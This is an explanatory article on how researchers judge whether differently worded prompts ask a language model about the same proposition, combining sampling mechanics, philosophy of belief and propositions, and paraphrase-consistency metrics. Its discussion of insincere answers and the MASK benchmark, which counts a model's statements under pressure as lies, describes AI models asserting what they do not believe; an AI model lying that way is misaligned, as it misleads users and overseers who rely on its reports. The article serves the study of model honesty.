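# Deciding When Two Prompts Ask a Language Model About the Same Proposition

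## Why does it matter which prompts ask the same question?

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program trained on large amounts of writing to continue a given text piece by piece. Researchers often want to know whether a model believes a claim, or whether it ever asserts the opposite of what it believes. They usually ask the model several questions, and treat agreement among the answers as a sign of belief and conflict as a sign that something is wrong. This works only if the questions are about the same claim, which is harder to decide than it sounds.

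### Prompts and sampled answers

The prompt is all the text that goes into the model, which is often more than what the user typed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems act differently from one run to the next, notes that it may also include instructions the user never sees, the earlier conversation, documents the software has looked up, and the output of other programs. Two people who type identical words can therefore send the model different prompts.

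The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well that token would come next, and the scores then become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Software called the decoder draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats with the longer text. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example with four candidate tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1 the top token has a probability of about 64%, so more than a third of runs pick a different token. Its probability rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 45% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, by convention, the decoder always takes the top token.

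A model can thus give different answers to the same prompt even though the model has not changed. Some of this variation remains even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a Qwen model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City". The responses differed because the server processes requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the server, and it slightly alters the rounding in the arithmetic. Such small changes matter mainly when more than one token has a substantial probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation was negligible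 for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

### Beliefs and propositions

Belief attribution means saying that a model believes something, based on its answers, its actions or its internal states. Philosophers use "belief" in a thin sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes it as the attitude of taking something to be the case, which requires no reflection or conviction, so a person can believe that there is a mug on the desk without thinking about it. Someone who believes something will usually agree with it when speaking frankly, be surprised to find it false, accept what follows from it, and rely on it when making plans. These signs do not always appear together. The encyclopedia gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet about it, so an observer who relied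 only on speech would miss the belief.

Whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense is contested, and much of the experimental work goes ahead without settling the question. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from a view quoted from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) infers a model's beliefs from its answers to questions. It cites a behavioural condition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, by which a model believes P if "it consistently outputs P or text strings of similar content consistent with P" when asked directly about P. The condition is sensible, but to apply it a researcher must already know which strings have similar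 content and which questions are directly about P.

P here stands for a proposition. A sentence is a string of words, and a proposition is what those words express, which can be true or false and which different people can believe. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are two sentences that express one proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* gives a case where the same words express different propositions. Smith, in London, looks out of the window and believes that it is raining. Ramirez, in Madrid, also believes that it is raining because he trusts yesterday's forecast, but the sun is out. They would use the same words, but Smith is right and Ramirez is wrong, so they cannot believe the same proposition. Comparing the wording of two prompts therefore will not show whether they ask about the same proposition, and philosophers disagree about how finely to tell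 propositions apart.

A question is neither true nor false; only the question and its answer together assert something. Answering "Yes" to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" asserts that Canberra is the capital. "Which city is the capital of Australia?" offers no such claim to accept, so the answer has to supply the city. Two prompts ask about the same proposition when answers to both would affirm or deny the same claim. A matching criterion is the rule a study uses to decide whether two prompts meet this condition, and many studies use one without stating it.

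### Six prompts about one capital

The capital of Australia is Canberra, though many people would guess Sydney, which is larger and better known. Here are six prompts that all have something to do with that fact:

1. "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?"
2. "Which city is the capital of Australia?"
3. "Is it false that Canberra is the capital of Australia?"
4. "In which city does Australia's federal parliament sit?"
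5. A travel-planning task that depends on the answer, such as "I live in Melbourne and want to spend a weekend in the national capital. Plan my trip."
6. Prompt 1 again, put to a model that has instructions to play a character who denies that Canberra is the capital.

A well-informed and straightforward model would answer "yes" to prompt 1, "Canberra" to prompts 2 and 4, and "no" to prompt 3, and its itinerary for prompt 5 would end in Canberra. The right answer to prompt 6 is unclear because the question repeats prompt 1 word for word, but the reply may belong to the character. Smolin and Wilder note that a belief could belong to the underlying model, to a single running copy of it processing a particular text, or to the model while it adopts a persona. A "no" to prompt 6 is evidence against a belief only if the holder of the belief is also the one answering.

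### Four readings of a conflict

Suppose a model answers "yes" to prompt 1 and "Sydney" to prompt 4. It seems to treat Canberra as the capital but Sydney as the place where the country's parliament meets. There are at least four ways to interpret these answers.

When a model answers two prompts differently, the difference may be sampling noise. If a model says "yes" to a prompt with a probability of 80% and "no" otherwise, two runs of that prompt will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so a disagreement between single runs of two different prompts is weak evidence of anything. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports ten runs of each of 270 prompts on several models. Claude 4.7 gave consistent answers to 249 of them. Asked whether HTTPS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, makes a site safe, it said in one run that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and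 the identity of the domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers had scored highly for quality. Deciding whether two answers conflict also takes some judgement about their content. "Queens" and "New York City" are different strings, but as answers to where Feynman was born they are compatible, because Queens is part of New York City.

The two prompts may instead ask different questions. Capital is an official status, and a country's parliament can sit in a different city. In the Netherlands, Amsterdam is the capital and parliament sits in The Hague. Someone who thought Australia had the same arrangement could believe that Canberra is the capital and that parliament meets in Sydney. They would be wrong about parliament but not inconsistent.

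A third possibility is that the model has no stable belief about where Australia is governed from. Its answers may instead come from separate habits learned from its training text, one triggered by "capital of Australia" and the other by "Australia's federal parliament".

Finally, one of the answers may be insincere, meaning that the model believes one thing and says another. This seems unlikely for prompts 1 and 4, because neither gives the model a reason to say something false. For prompts 1 and 6, it is the first explanation that comes to mind, since the instructions in prompt 6 call for a denial. But an actor who denies a fact on stage is not lying, and prompt 6 may similarly be asking what the character would say.

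Repeating the prompts is a reasonably good way to test for noise. If the model answers "yes" to prompt 1 in all of a hundred runs, and "Sydney" to prompt 4 just as often, chance is no longer a serious explanation. Repetition doesn't rule out any of the other three readings, because each is compatible with perfectly steady answers.

A researcher could try a follow-up question: "Does Australia's federal parliament sit in the national capital?" If the model answers "yes", its three answers cannot all be true. But concluding that the model contradicts itself requires assuming that "capital" refers to the same thing in the follow-up as in prompt 1, and that "yes" to the follow-up bears on the claim ruled out by the answer "Sydney". These are judgements about which prompts concern which propositions. The follow-up was supposed to replace such judgements, and a further prompt would require more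 of them.

The three remaining readings differ on whether the two answers are about the same proposition. To say that the model has no stable belief about a proposition, a researcher must hold that both answers were about that proposition. To call an answer insincere, the researcher must hold that it denies the same proposition the model believes. If the prompts asked two different questions, the answers show neither instability nor insincerity. The answers count against the model's belief that Canberra is the capital under a rule that prompts 1 and 4 ask about the same proposition, but under a rule that they don't, the same answers show one true belief and one false one, both stable. The transcript doesn't determine which rule is right. Even with a rule, a real conflict can come from confusion or from insincerity, and to tell these apart a researcher has to look at what reason the model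 had to say something false.

### Verdicts that presuppose a match

Anyone who reports a conflict as "inconsistency" or "a lie" has therefore already chosen a matching criterion. Some researchers choose it carefully. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out two of the four readings, noise and different questions, before drawing any conclusion. To rule out noise, they had the models always take the top token. To rule out different questions, they had one language model judge whether each rewording asked for exactly the same information as the original, and a second model check that each version followed from the other. Human annotators who looked at about 1,250 of the pairs agreed that the questions were the same in 92–98% of cases. The researchers reported the remaining conflicts as inconsistency, since the questions covered trivia and mathematics,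 where a model has little reason to lie. For some models, these conflicts appeared in as many as 47% of the sets of rewordings.

That inference is fair as long as their two checks are the right rule for sameness. Their guard against noise also has a weakness. If a model always takes the top token and gives one answer a probability of 51% and the other 49%, it will produce the first answer every time. A rewording that reverses those probabilities switches the answer. The two answers then seem to contradict each other, even though the model's probabilities have hardly moved.

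*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) treats a question and its logical equivalents as the same question, so a model contradicts itself if it agrees that cats are mammals but answers "no" when the same claim is phrased as a double negation. Under a different rule, one might say that the model misread the negation without changing its view about cats. Calling a statement a lie can also depend on whether two prompts ask about the same proposition. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts a statement made under pressure as a lie if it departs from the belief the model expressed under neutral questioning.

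Four matching criteria cover most of what researchers do, sometimes in combination:

- Rewording: two prompts match if one is a paraphrase of the other, with the meaning kept.
- Mutual entailment: two prompts match if the sentences they ask about each follow from the other.
- Consequences: a prompt counts as a test of a belief if its answer should follow from that belief, as when Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory*, expect a system that believes eagles are birds to say that eagles lay eggs.
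- Shared latent belief: prompts belong together if a single hidden number, which Smolin and Wilder infer from a model's answers to some of them, predicts its answers to the others.

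## What do philosophers say makes two sentences express one proposition?

All four matching criteria assume that differently worded prompts can ask about the same proposition. Philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about when two sentences express the same proposition, and much of the disagreement is about how finely to distinguish propositions. If the distinctions are coarse, many prompts ask about the same proposition, so a model has many chances to contradict itself. Finer distinctions would reclassify some of those contradictions as answers to different questions.

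### Sets of possible worlds

The coarsest view with wide support comes from Robert Stalnaker, who defended it in *Inquiry* (1984), and from David Lewis. They start from possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The proposition that a sentence $S$ expresses is the set of worlds in which $S$ is true:

$$P_S = \{w : S \text{ is true at } w\}$$

On one view, to believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia is to rule out every possible world where it isn't. Two sentences express one proposition when they are true in exactly the same worlds, which means each follows from the other. Answering "yes" to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" therefore affirms the same proposition as answering "no" to "Is it false that Canberra is the capital of Australia?", despite the different wording. The view is also attractive because it doesn't tie belief to language, so a dog can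 believe that its owner is at the door.

Treating a proposition as a set of possible worlds causes a problem in mathematics. "7 + 5 = 12" and "There are infinitely many primes" are both true in every possible world. On this view, both sentences express the set of all worlds, so a child who believes the sum already believes the theorem about primes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) calls a concept "hyperintensional" if it distinguishes between necessarily equivalent claims, as belief certainly seems to.

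The problem also arises outside mathematics. Let $B$ be the set of worlds compatible with everything Ann believes, so that Ann believes $P$ when $B \subseteq P$. If $P$ entails $Q$, then $P \subseteq Q$, so $B \subseteq Q$ and Ann believes $Q$ too. She therefore believes every consequence of her beliefs, however long the proof.

Stalnaker replied that someone who learns a theorem learns something about a sentence. The words "There are infinitely many primes" could have meant something false, and the student finds out that they express the necessary truth. Critics such as Hartry Field objected that the student already knows what each word means and how the words combine. Those facts entail that the sentence is true, so by the derivation above the student should have believed it was true all along.

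### Propositions with parts

Bertrand Russell held that propositions have parts, so that the proposition that Canberra is the capital of Australia contains the city, the country and the relation of being a capital. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* explains that the parts of a proposition are the meanings of the sentence's parts, bound together in roughly the arrangement the sentence has. On this view, the sum and the theorem about primes express different propositions, since only the sum involves the number 7. *Hyperintensional propositions* (2015) argues that anyone who extends the possible-worlds view far enough to draw such distinctions ends up with structures very like Russell's.

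Russell's structures are still too coarse to handle Gottlob Frege's best-known case. Ancient astronomers called Venus Hesperus when it appeared in the evening and Phosphorus when it appeared in the morning, not yet knowing that the two were the same planet. An astronomer who understood both names could accept "Hesperus is Hesperus" and doubt "Hesperus is Phosphorus" without any lapse in logic. But both names stand for Venus, so if a name contributes only the thing it stands for, the two sentences express one proposition, which the astronomer would be both accepting and doubting. Frege concluded that a name also has a sense, roughly a way of presenting its object, and that what people believe, which he called a thought, consists of senses.

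Rattan and Durand (2022), in *Mates and the hierarchy*, turn this reasoning into a test. Two thoughts are the same exactly when nobody could take conflicting attitudes to them, such as accepting one and rejecting the other, without being irrational or understanding them only partly. So if a model accepts one prompt and rejects another only because it loses track of a double negation, the conflict is no reason to count two thoughts. To apply the test to a language model, researchers must first decide how rational the model is and how well it understood the prompts, which are often the things they hoped to learn from its answers.

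The test also causes trouble for definitions, a problem philosophers call the paradox of analysis. If a person can learn something from being told that all brothers are male siblings, they could doubt it without doubting that all brothers are brothers. By the test, these are then different thoughts, and it is unclear how "male sibling" could be an analysis of "brother". But if they are the same thought, nobody could learn anything from the definition.

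In 1947, Rudolf Carnap proposed two standards. Expressions have the same intension if they are logically equivalent, as "brother" and "male sibling" are. Sentences meet the stricter standard of intensional isomorphism if they are built in the same way and each part of one has the same intension as the corresponding part of the other. Two sentences that differ only in that one uses "brother" and the other "male sibling" fail the stricter standard, because "brother" is a single word and "male sibling" combines two. Carnap allowed one sentence to replace another inside a belief report only if the two met the stricter standard.

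Benson Mates found a problem in 1950. In a version that uses the synonyms "lawyer" and "attorney", compare these two sentences:

- Nobody doubts that anyone who thinks lawyers are rich thinks lawyers are rich.
- Nobody doubts that anyone who thinks lawyers are rich thinks attorneys are rich.

The sentence that mentions only lawyers is true. But some philosophers doubt that everyone who thinks lawyers are rich thinks attorneys are rich, because a person might suppose that "attorney" means a law student. Even if those philosophers are wrong, their doubt makes the sentence about attorneys false, although that sentence differs from the true one only by a synonym.

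The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications of the Logistic Method* sets out Alonzo Church's reply. In a language whose only word for both "lawyer" and "attorney" is "shmoyer", Mates's two sentences would have the same translation, so they can't differ in truth. Church thought that anyone who seems to doubt that attorneys are lawyers really doubts something about the words, such as whether "attorney" applies to the same people as "lawyer". Tyler Burge objected that an English speaker accepts the truism that "attorney" applies to someone if and only if they are an attorney, so a doubt about the word becomes a doubt about attorneys again. The entry defends Church's view against this objection, because a person who doesn't know what "attorney" means can't rely on the truism. But it adds that Church never explained how a person who does know the meaning could have the doubt about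 the words.

If Mates is right, no two differently worded sentences are interchangeable in every belief report, so two sentences express the same proposition only if their wording is the same. Rewording a prompt could then never test a belief. Church's position is more useful for comparing prompts. On his view, though, a model that answers differently about lawyers and attorneys may be wrong about a word while its view of the profession stays the same.

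### Kripke's puzzle about Pierre

Saul Kripke showed in 1979 that belief reports lead to contradictions even if nobody swaps one name for another. He used two principles, which are stated in a teaching handout, *Kripke*. By the disquotational principle, a normal English speaker who sincerely and reflectively assents to a sentence believes what it expresses, and a similar principle applies to French. By the translation principle, if a sentence is true in its own language, any translation of it is also true. Both sound harmless, and any researcher who takes a "yes" as a sign of belief relies on something like the disquotational principle.

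The puzzle goes as follows:

1. Pierre grows up in France and speaks only French. He hears about a famous city called Londres and sincerely says "Londres est jolie".
2. By disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
3. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
4. Pierre moves to an ugly part of London and picks up English from the neighbours. He never realises that this is the city he calls Londres, and he sincerely says "London is not pretty".
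5. By disquotation in English, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.
6. Pierre has not changed his mind about Londres, so he now has contradictory beliefs.

Yet Pierre could be a brilliant logician and still have no way to spot a mistake, because he lacks a fact about geography. Kripke also gave a stronger form of disquotation, by which a speaker who isn't reticent will be disposed to assent to a sentence if and only if they believe it. Pierre won't assent to "London is pretty", so he doesn't believe that London is pretty. But by step 3, he does believe it. Our description of Pierre is now contradictory, as well as his beliefs.

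Kripke found that someone can accept and deny the same sentence without noticing a conflict, even when it involves a single name in a single language. Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski, and later of a politician called Paderewski, and doesn't realise that they are the same man. He agrees in one conversation that Paderewski had musical talent and denies it in another. So a person who is asked the same question twice, word for word, may not take it as the same question.

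A defender of possible worlds can reply by separating what Pierre believes from the words used to report it. Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, accepts both belief reports but denies that Pierre is inconsistent. He describes a world in which the beautiful city that the French call Londres is Bristol, rebuilt and renamed after a Sir Ogdred Londer, while London has decayed into slums. Everything would have looked the same to Pierre, and all his beliefs would be true. But London is ugly in that world, so the object of Pierre's belief can't be the set of worlds where London is pretty. His belief is about whatever plays the role, for him, of the city he heard about in France.

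Lewis did not claim to have a full analysis of belief reports, but his argument shows that a researcher can be right about which proposition each prompt expresses and still be wrong about whether the answers conflict. This can happen because the words of the prompt may not capture the belief that produced the answer.

### Quine on translation

Kripke assumes that "London is pretty" is the correct translation of "Londres est jolie". Willard Van Orman Quine doubted that evidence settles whether a translation is correct. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that it means "Rabbit" and starts asking "Gavagai?" in different situations. People answer "Evet" or "Yok", and the linguist has to work out which means "yes". One way is to repeat people's own remarks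 back to them and note which word they usually reply with.

Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence, for a given speaker at a given time, as a pair of classes: the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent and those that would prompt dissent. If "Gavagai", a sentence in an unfamiliar language, has the same stimulus meaning as "Rabbit", a linguist can reasonably translate one as the other. But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are undetached rabbit parts. Assent and dissent therefore can't show whether the speaker is talking about rabbits or parts of them, and asking further questions doesn't help, because the linguist has to translate those too.

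The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* distinguishes the claim behind the rabbit example from a bolder one. In the rabbit example, the translations differ over what the parts of a sentence refer to, but the whole sentence conveys the same thing on either translation. Quine thought he had a "trivial proof" of this first claim. The bolder claim is that two translation manuals could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and yet translate whole sentences in ways that aren't equivalent at all. Quine gave no realistic example of this and later called it a "conjecture". According to the entry, the usual argument for it is weak, because a good translation has to preserve connections between sentences, such as which ones a speaker will accept after accepting others, as well as connections between sentences and sensory stimulation. Perhaps only one manual would preserve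 both.

Quine rejected propositions because he saw no clear standard for when two of them are the same. He treated belief as a relation between a person and a sentence, usually one in the language of whoever reports the belief. He still thought most belief reports are true or false because of a person's nervous system and dispositions to act. He thought a few, such as reports of belief in the essential nobility of man, might reflect nothing beyond lip service. Interpretationists, who hold that a system believes whatever best makes sense of its behaviour, start from similar evidence but are less sceptical about belief.

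One can reject the bold conjecture and still accept the modest point that yes and no answers alone don't fix which prompts match.

### Dividing the believer

Other philosophers keep the coarse propositions and explain conflicting answers by facts about the believer. Stalnaker and Lewis both suggested that people's beliefs come in fragments. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis recalled having believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He didn't notice the inconsistency because he never used all three beliefs together. Different fragments, each consistent, guided him on different occasions.

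In the earlier notation, Ann now has several sets of worlds, $B_1, B_2, \ldots$, instead of one set $B$. She believes whatever follows from any one of them, but she need not believe what follows only when two are combined. This also gives Stalnaker an answer to Field, because the student may have the facts about word meanings in separate fragments and never put them together.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop the idea by asking what information a person has available for a given purpose. Someone may fail to think of an English word ending in "mt" yet say at once, when asked, that "dreamt" does. A list of what the person knows would give the wrong prediction for one of these two tasks, whether it included this fact about "dreamt" or left it out. Elga and Rayo would instead record that the information is available for recognising the word but not for finding it.

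Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek treat belief as relative to questions. On their view, a question divides the possible worlds into cells, one for each complete answer. "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" creates two cells, and "Which city is the capital of Australia?" creates one for each candidate city. A person can have a view on the yes-or-no question without having an answer ready for the open one.

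Stalnaker's example of William III shows why this approach is useful. In 1700, William believed that England could avoid a war with France. If England avoids a war with France, it avoids a nuclear war with France, but it would be odd to say that William believed England could avoid a nuclear war. On Yalcin's approach, William had no such belief because he had never considered any question that distinguishes nuclear wars from other wars. Hoek adds that people act on their answers to the questions a decision raises.

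These views make testable predictions. If a conflict comes from fragments, having the believer consider both questions together should tend to remove it, as thinking about the street and the railway together would have done for Lewis. Pierre can consider "Londres est jolie" and "London is not pretty" together without seeing a problem, so fragmentation doesn't explain his case. Neither view separates two theorems of arithmetic, because a necessary truth holds in all the worlds of every fragment, and "Are there infinitely many primes?" has only one possible answer and therefore only one cell. Both views still need Stalnaker's idea that mathematical ignorance is about sentences.

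### Five pairs of sentences

Here are five pairs on which the views can be compared:

- Active and passive: "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse was chased by the cat".
- Right and left: "The cup is right of the dog" and "The dog is left of the cup", seen from one position.
- Two names: "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright".
- Two theorems: "7 + 5 = 12" and "There are infinitely many primes".
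- Translation: "London is pretty" and "Londres est jolie".

The entries are based on Kripke's view that a name stands for the same thing in every possible world. The exception is the row for intensional isomorphism, which follows Carnap, who did not assume this. Several entries are judgement calls because the views in the table leave some details open.

| View | Active and passive | Right and left | Two names | Two theorems | Translation |
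|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of worlds | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Russellian structure | Same, if voice is only grammar | Different, unless "right of" and "left of" stand for one relation | Same | Different | Same |
| Fregean thoughts | Same | Probably the same | Different | Different | Same for most bilinguals, different for Pierre |
| Intensional isomorphism | Different as written | Different | Different | Different | Same, if the city names share an intension |
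| Quine's stimulus meaning | Same | Same | Different for someone who thinks there are two planets | Same for someone who always accepts both | Same for most bilinguals, different for Pierre |
| Fragmentation | Same | Same | Same, though answers may come from different fragments | Same; any ignorance is about the sentences | Same, with Pierre unexplained |
| Question-sensitive belief | Same | Same | Same | Same; any ignorance is about the sentences | Same, with Pierre unexplained |

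The entry for Quine under the two theorems is odd because he counts a stimulation as prompting assent only if the speaker would have dissented without it. A mathematician who always accepts both theorems is never prompted to assent to either, so both have the same empty stimulus meaning.

Frege's view comes closest to how most people would sort these pairs, but it makes the match depend on what a rational thinker could doubt, and in the last column that differs from person to person. Carnap's rule is too strict to be much use for comparing prompts, because it separates even the active and passive versions of a sentence, and that is about the mildest rewording there is. Most of the views agree about that pair, and the serious disagreement is over names and mathematics. A study whose prompts involve theorems, or different names for the same person or place, therefore needs to justify its matches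 more fully than one that only rearranges sentences. Whether models give the same answers across languages is a separate question.

### When different propositions get the same answer

In all five pairs, the risk is that someone gives different answers although the proposition may be the same. Moore's paradox, which G. E. Moore discussed in 1942, shows the opposite risk, that someone gives the same answer although the propositions differ. "Is it raining?" is about the weather, and "Do you believe that it is raining?" is about the person who answers. These are different propositions on every view above that has propositions, because it can rain without anyone noticing. Still, a sincere speaker who has an opinion about the rain will answer both questions alike.

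"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd even though it could easily be true. Moore explained this by saying that a person who asserts something implies that they believe it. For the same reason, a rule that matched prompts by how reliably their answers agree would wrongly treat "Is it raining?" and "Do you believe that it is raining?" as asking about the same proposition.

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognise the absurdity. They picked 200 simple claims generated by a language model, such as "The side gate is closed", and turned each into three sentences: one adding "but I don't believe that", a harmless one adding "but that's okay", and a flat contradiction. They told twelve models that a person had sincerely said one of these, and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences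 most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least, which is also how people rank them. The only exception was Claude Haiku 5.5 when it reasoned before answering.

The researchers then changed the wording and the situation separately. Rewording the Moorean sentence, or inserting other material in the middle, did not make any family of models accept it more often. In another version, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and adds "but I don't believe that" as a comment. This makes sense, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit anyone to it. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and 40 when they didn't. For the harmless sentence, it rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. This is fairly good evidence that the models respond to what Robin is doing with the words as well as to the words themselves.

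However, the models' judgements do not seem to come from thinking about what Robin would say. Zheng and colleagues had each model rate how likely Robin was to make various remarks in twelve situations and, separately, how likely each situation was given a remark. In one situation, Robin has strong evidence that something is true but believes it is false. Most models rated Robin as unlikely to make the Moorean remark there, but when given the remark, they rated that situation as a likely source. Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned first. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning, and the researchers conclude that the models apply a rule they have learned about such sentences. The researchers also note that written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reached its answer. The models were only asked about Robin,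 so these tests don't show whether a model's own answers to "Is it so?" and "Do you believe it?" would agree.

### Chalmers on contents for AI systems

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) examines what it would mean to seriously attribute beliefs to AI systems. He defines propositional interpretability as explaining a system through its attitudes to propositions, such as what it believes, what it wants and how probable it takes things to be. His long-term goal is a "thought log" that would list a system's most relevant attitudes as they change. A complete list may be impossible, because a system that believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$.

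Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that every use of language depends on the speaker's intentions for its meaning, and that language models don't have the right intentions. For example, "A bat is stuck in the window" can be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on what the speaker intends. If they are right, a model's "yes" affirms no proposition, even if people can learn true things from it. Chalmers, by contrast, thinks that models arguably inherit the meanings of the language they use. To avoid the dispute about minds, he also allows for "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have because it represents the current temperature and has a target.

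Chalmers considers several theories of contents without settling on one. He starts from the common view that propositions are structures of concepts, but allows sets of worlds or spatial structures for map-like representations, such as a mouse's sense of where places are. He also considers contents that depend only on what is inside the system. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different substance looks and behaves exactly like water. People there who say "water" mean that substance, so what they believe depends on their surroundings. Chalmers suggests that an interpreter can often use a description such as "the clear liquid around here" instead and lose little. The same approach would work for Pierre, whose beliefs look consistent once "the city I heard about in France" and "the city I live in" replace the two names.

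Chalmers also discusses models whose verdict on an issue depends on the prompt. He suggests that such a model makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief on the issue, much like people in what Schwitzgebel calls cases of "in-between believing". As with the answers about Canberra and Sydney, this assumes that the prompts raise the same issue.

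## Must a belief survive rewording?

A common way to check whether a model believes something is to ask again in different words. The rewording criterion treats a question and its paraphrase as asking about the same proposition. A model shows paraphrase invariance if it gives the same answer to both.

One argument for requiring a belief to survive rewording is that a belief isn't tied to any particular sentence. The belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia is about a city and a country, so someone who holds it should accept "Australia's capital is Canberra" as readily as "Canberra is the capital of Australia". If a model accepts one and rejects the other, its answers depend on wording, which the belief isn't about. Its "yes" also doesn't reliably predict how it will answer the next user, who will probably phrase the question differently. Researchers apply the same requirement to probes,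 small classifiers that read properties such as truth from a model's internal activations, when they test them on reworded sentences.

### Scoring agreement across wordings

Suppose a researcher asks one question in $n$ wordings. Pairwise consistency is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. If $k_a$ wordings get answer $a$, they form $k_a(k_a-1)/2$ matching pairs, out of $n(n-1)/2$ pairs in total, so:

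$$C = \frac{\sum_a k_a(k_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

With six wordings, five answers of "yes" and one of "no", this gives $(5 \times 4 + 1 \times 0)/(6 \times 5) = 20/30$, or 0.67, even though five of the six answers, or 83%, agree. The score is lower because the single "no" disagrees with each of the other five answers, so five of the fifteen pairs disagree.

| Answers to six wordings | Pairwise consistency | Share giving the commonest answer | All six the same? |
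|---|---|---|---|
| 6 "yes" | 1 | 100% | Yes |
| 5 "yes", 1 "no" | 0.67 | 83% | No |
| 4 "yes", 2 "no" | 0.47 | 67% | No |
| 3 "yes", 3 "no" | 0.40 | 50% | No |

Different studies use different columns of this table, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. The last column also depends on how many wordings the researcher tries. If a model has an independent 95% chance of giving its usual answer to each wording, and otherwise gives one alternative, its expected pairwise consistency is 90.5% for any number of wordings. But the chance that all its answers agree is about 74% for six wordings and 54% for twelve.

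A model that always says "yes" scores 1 for invariance, because it agrees in every wording that Canberra is the capital of Australia and also that Sydney is. Invariance is therefore at most a necessary condition for belief, and a high score means little without some idea of how often the model would answer consistently even if it had no belief.

Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, corrected for this. They put 200 opinion questions to five models, each in an original wording and five paraphrases, and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither" as answers. Three of the models gave their commonest answer about 90% of the time, and the other two were somewhat less steady. The researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ between originals and paraphrases with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance:

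$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If a model answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, two unrelated answers agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. An observed agreement of 88% then gives a kappa of only 0.33. In the actual results, kappa was 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 0.31 for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Much of the apparent stability of the last two models could come from favouring one answer.

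### Early tests on small models

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) applied the pairwise measure to BERT and similar models, which predict missing words. Its dataset, ParaRel, has 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns for 38 relations. For example, a model had to fill in the channel after "Homeland originally aired on" and "Homeland premiered on". The researchers measured consistency only for relations with a single right answer, because different answers to other relations can both be correct. Albania and Bulgaria, for instance, are both neighbours of Greece. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) used a revised version of ParaRel with the same restriction.

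Elazar and colleagues also restricted the models to answers of the right kind, which made agreement easier. Even so, the most consistent model, BERT-large, gave matching answers for only 61.1% of pairs. It got 48.1% of the facts right in a standard wording, but only 29.5% right in every wording. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

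In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) treated consistency under paraphrase as one sign that a model has beliefs. They fine-tuned models with only about 100 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to answer factual questions. Consistency was 69.5% on the zsRE dataset and 25.8% on Wikidata5m. On zsRE, it was 91.8% where the model had answered the main question correctly and 61.4% where it hadn't. The researchers concluded that the models had belief-like qualities "to only a limited extent".

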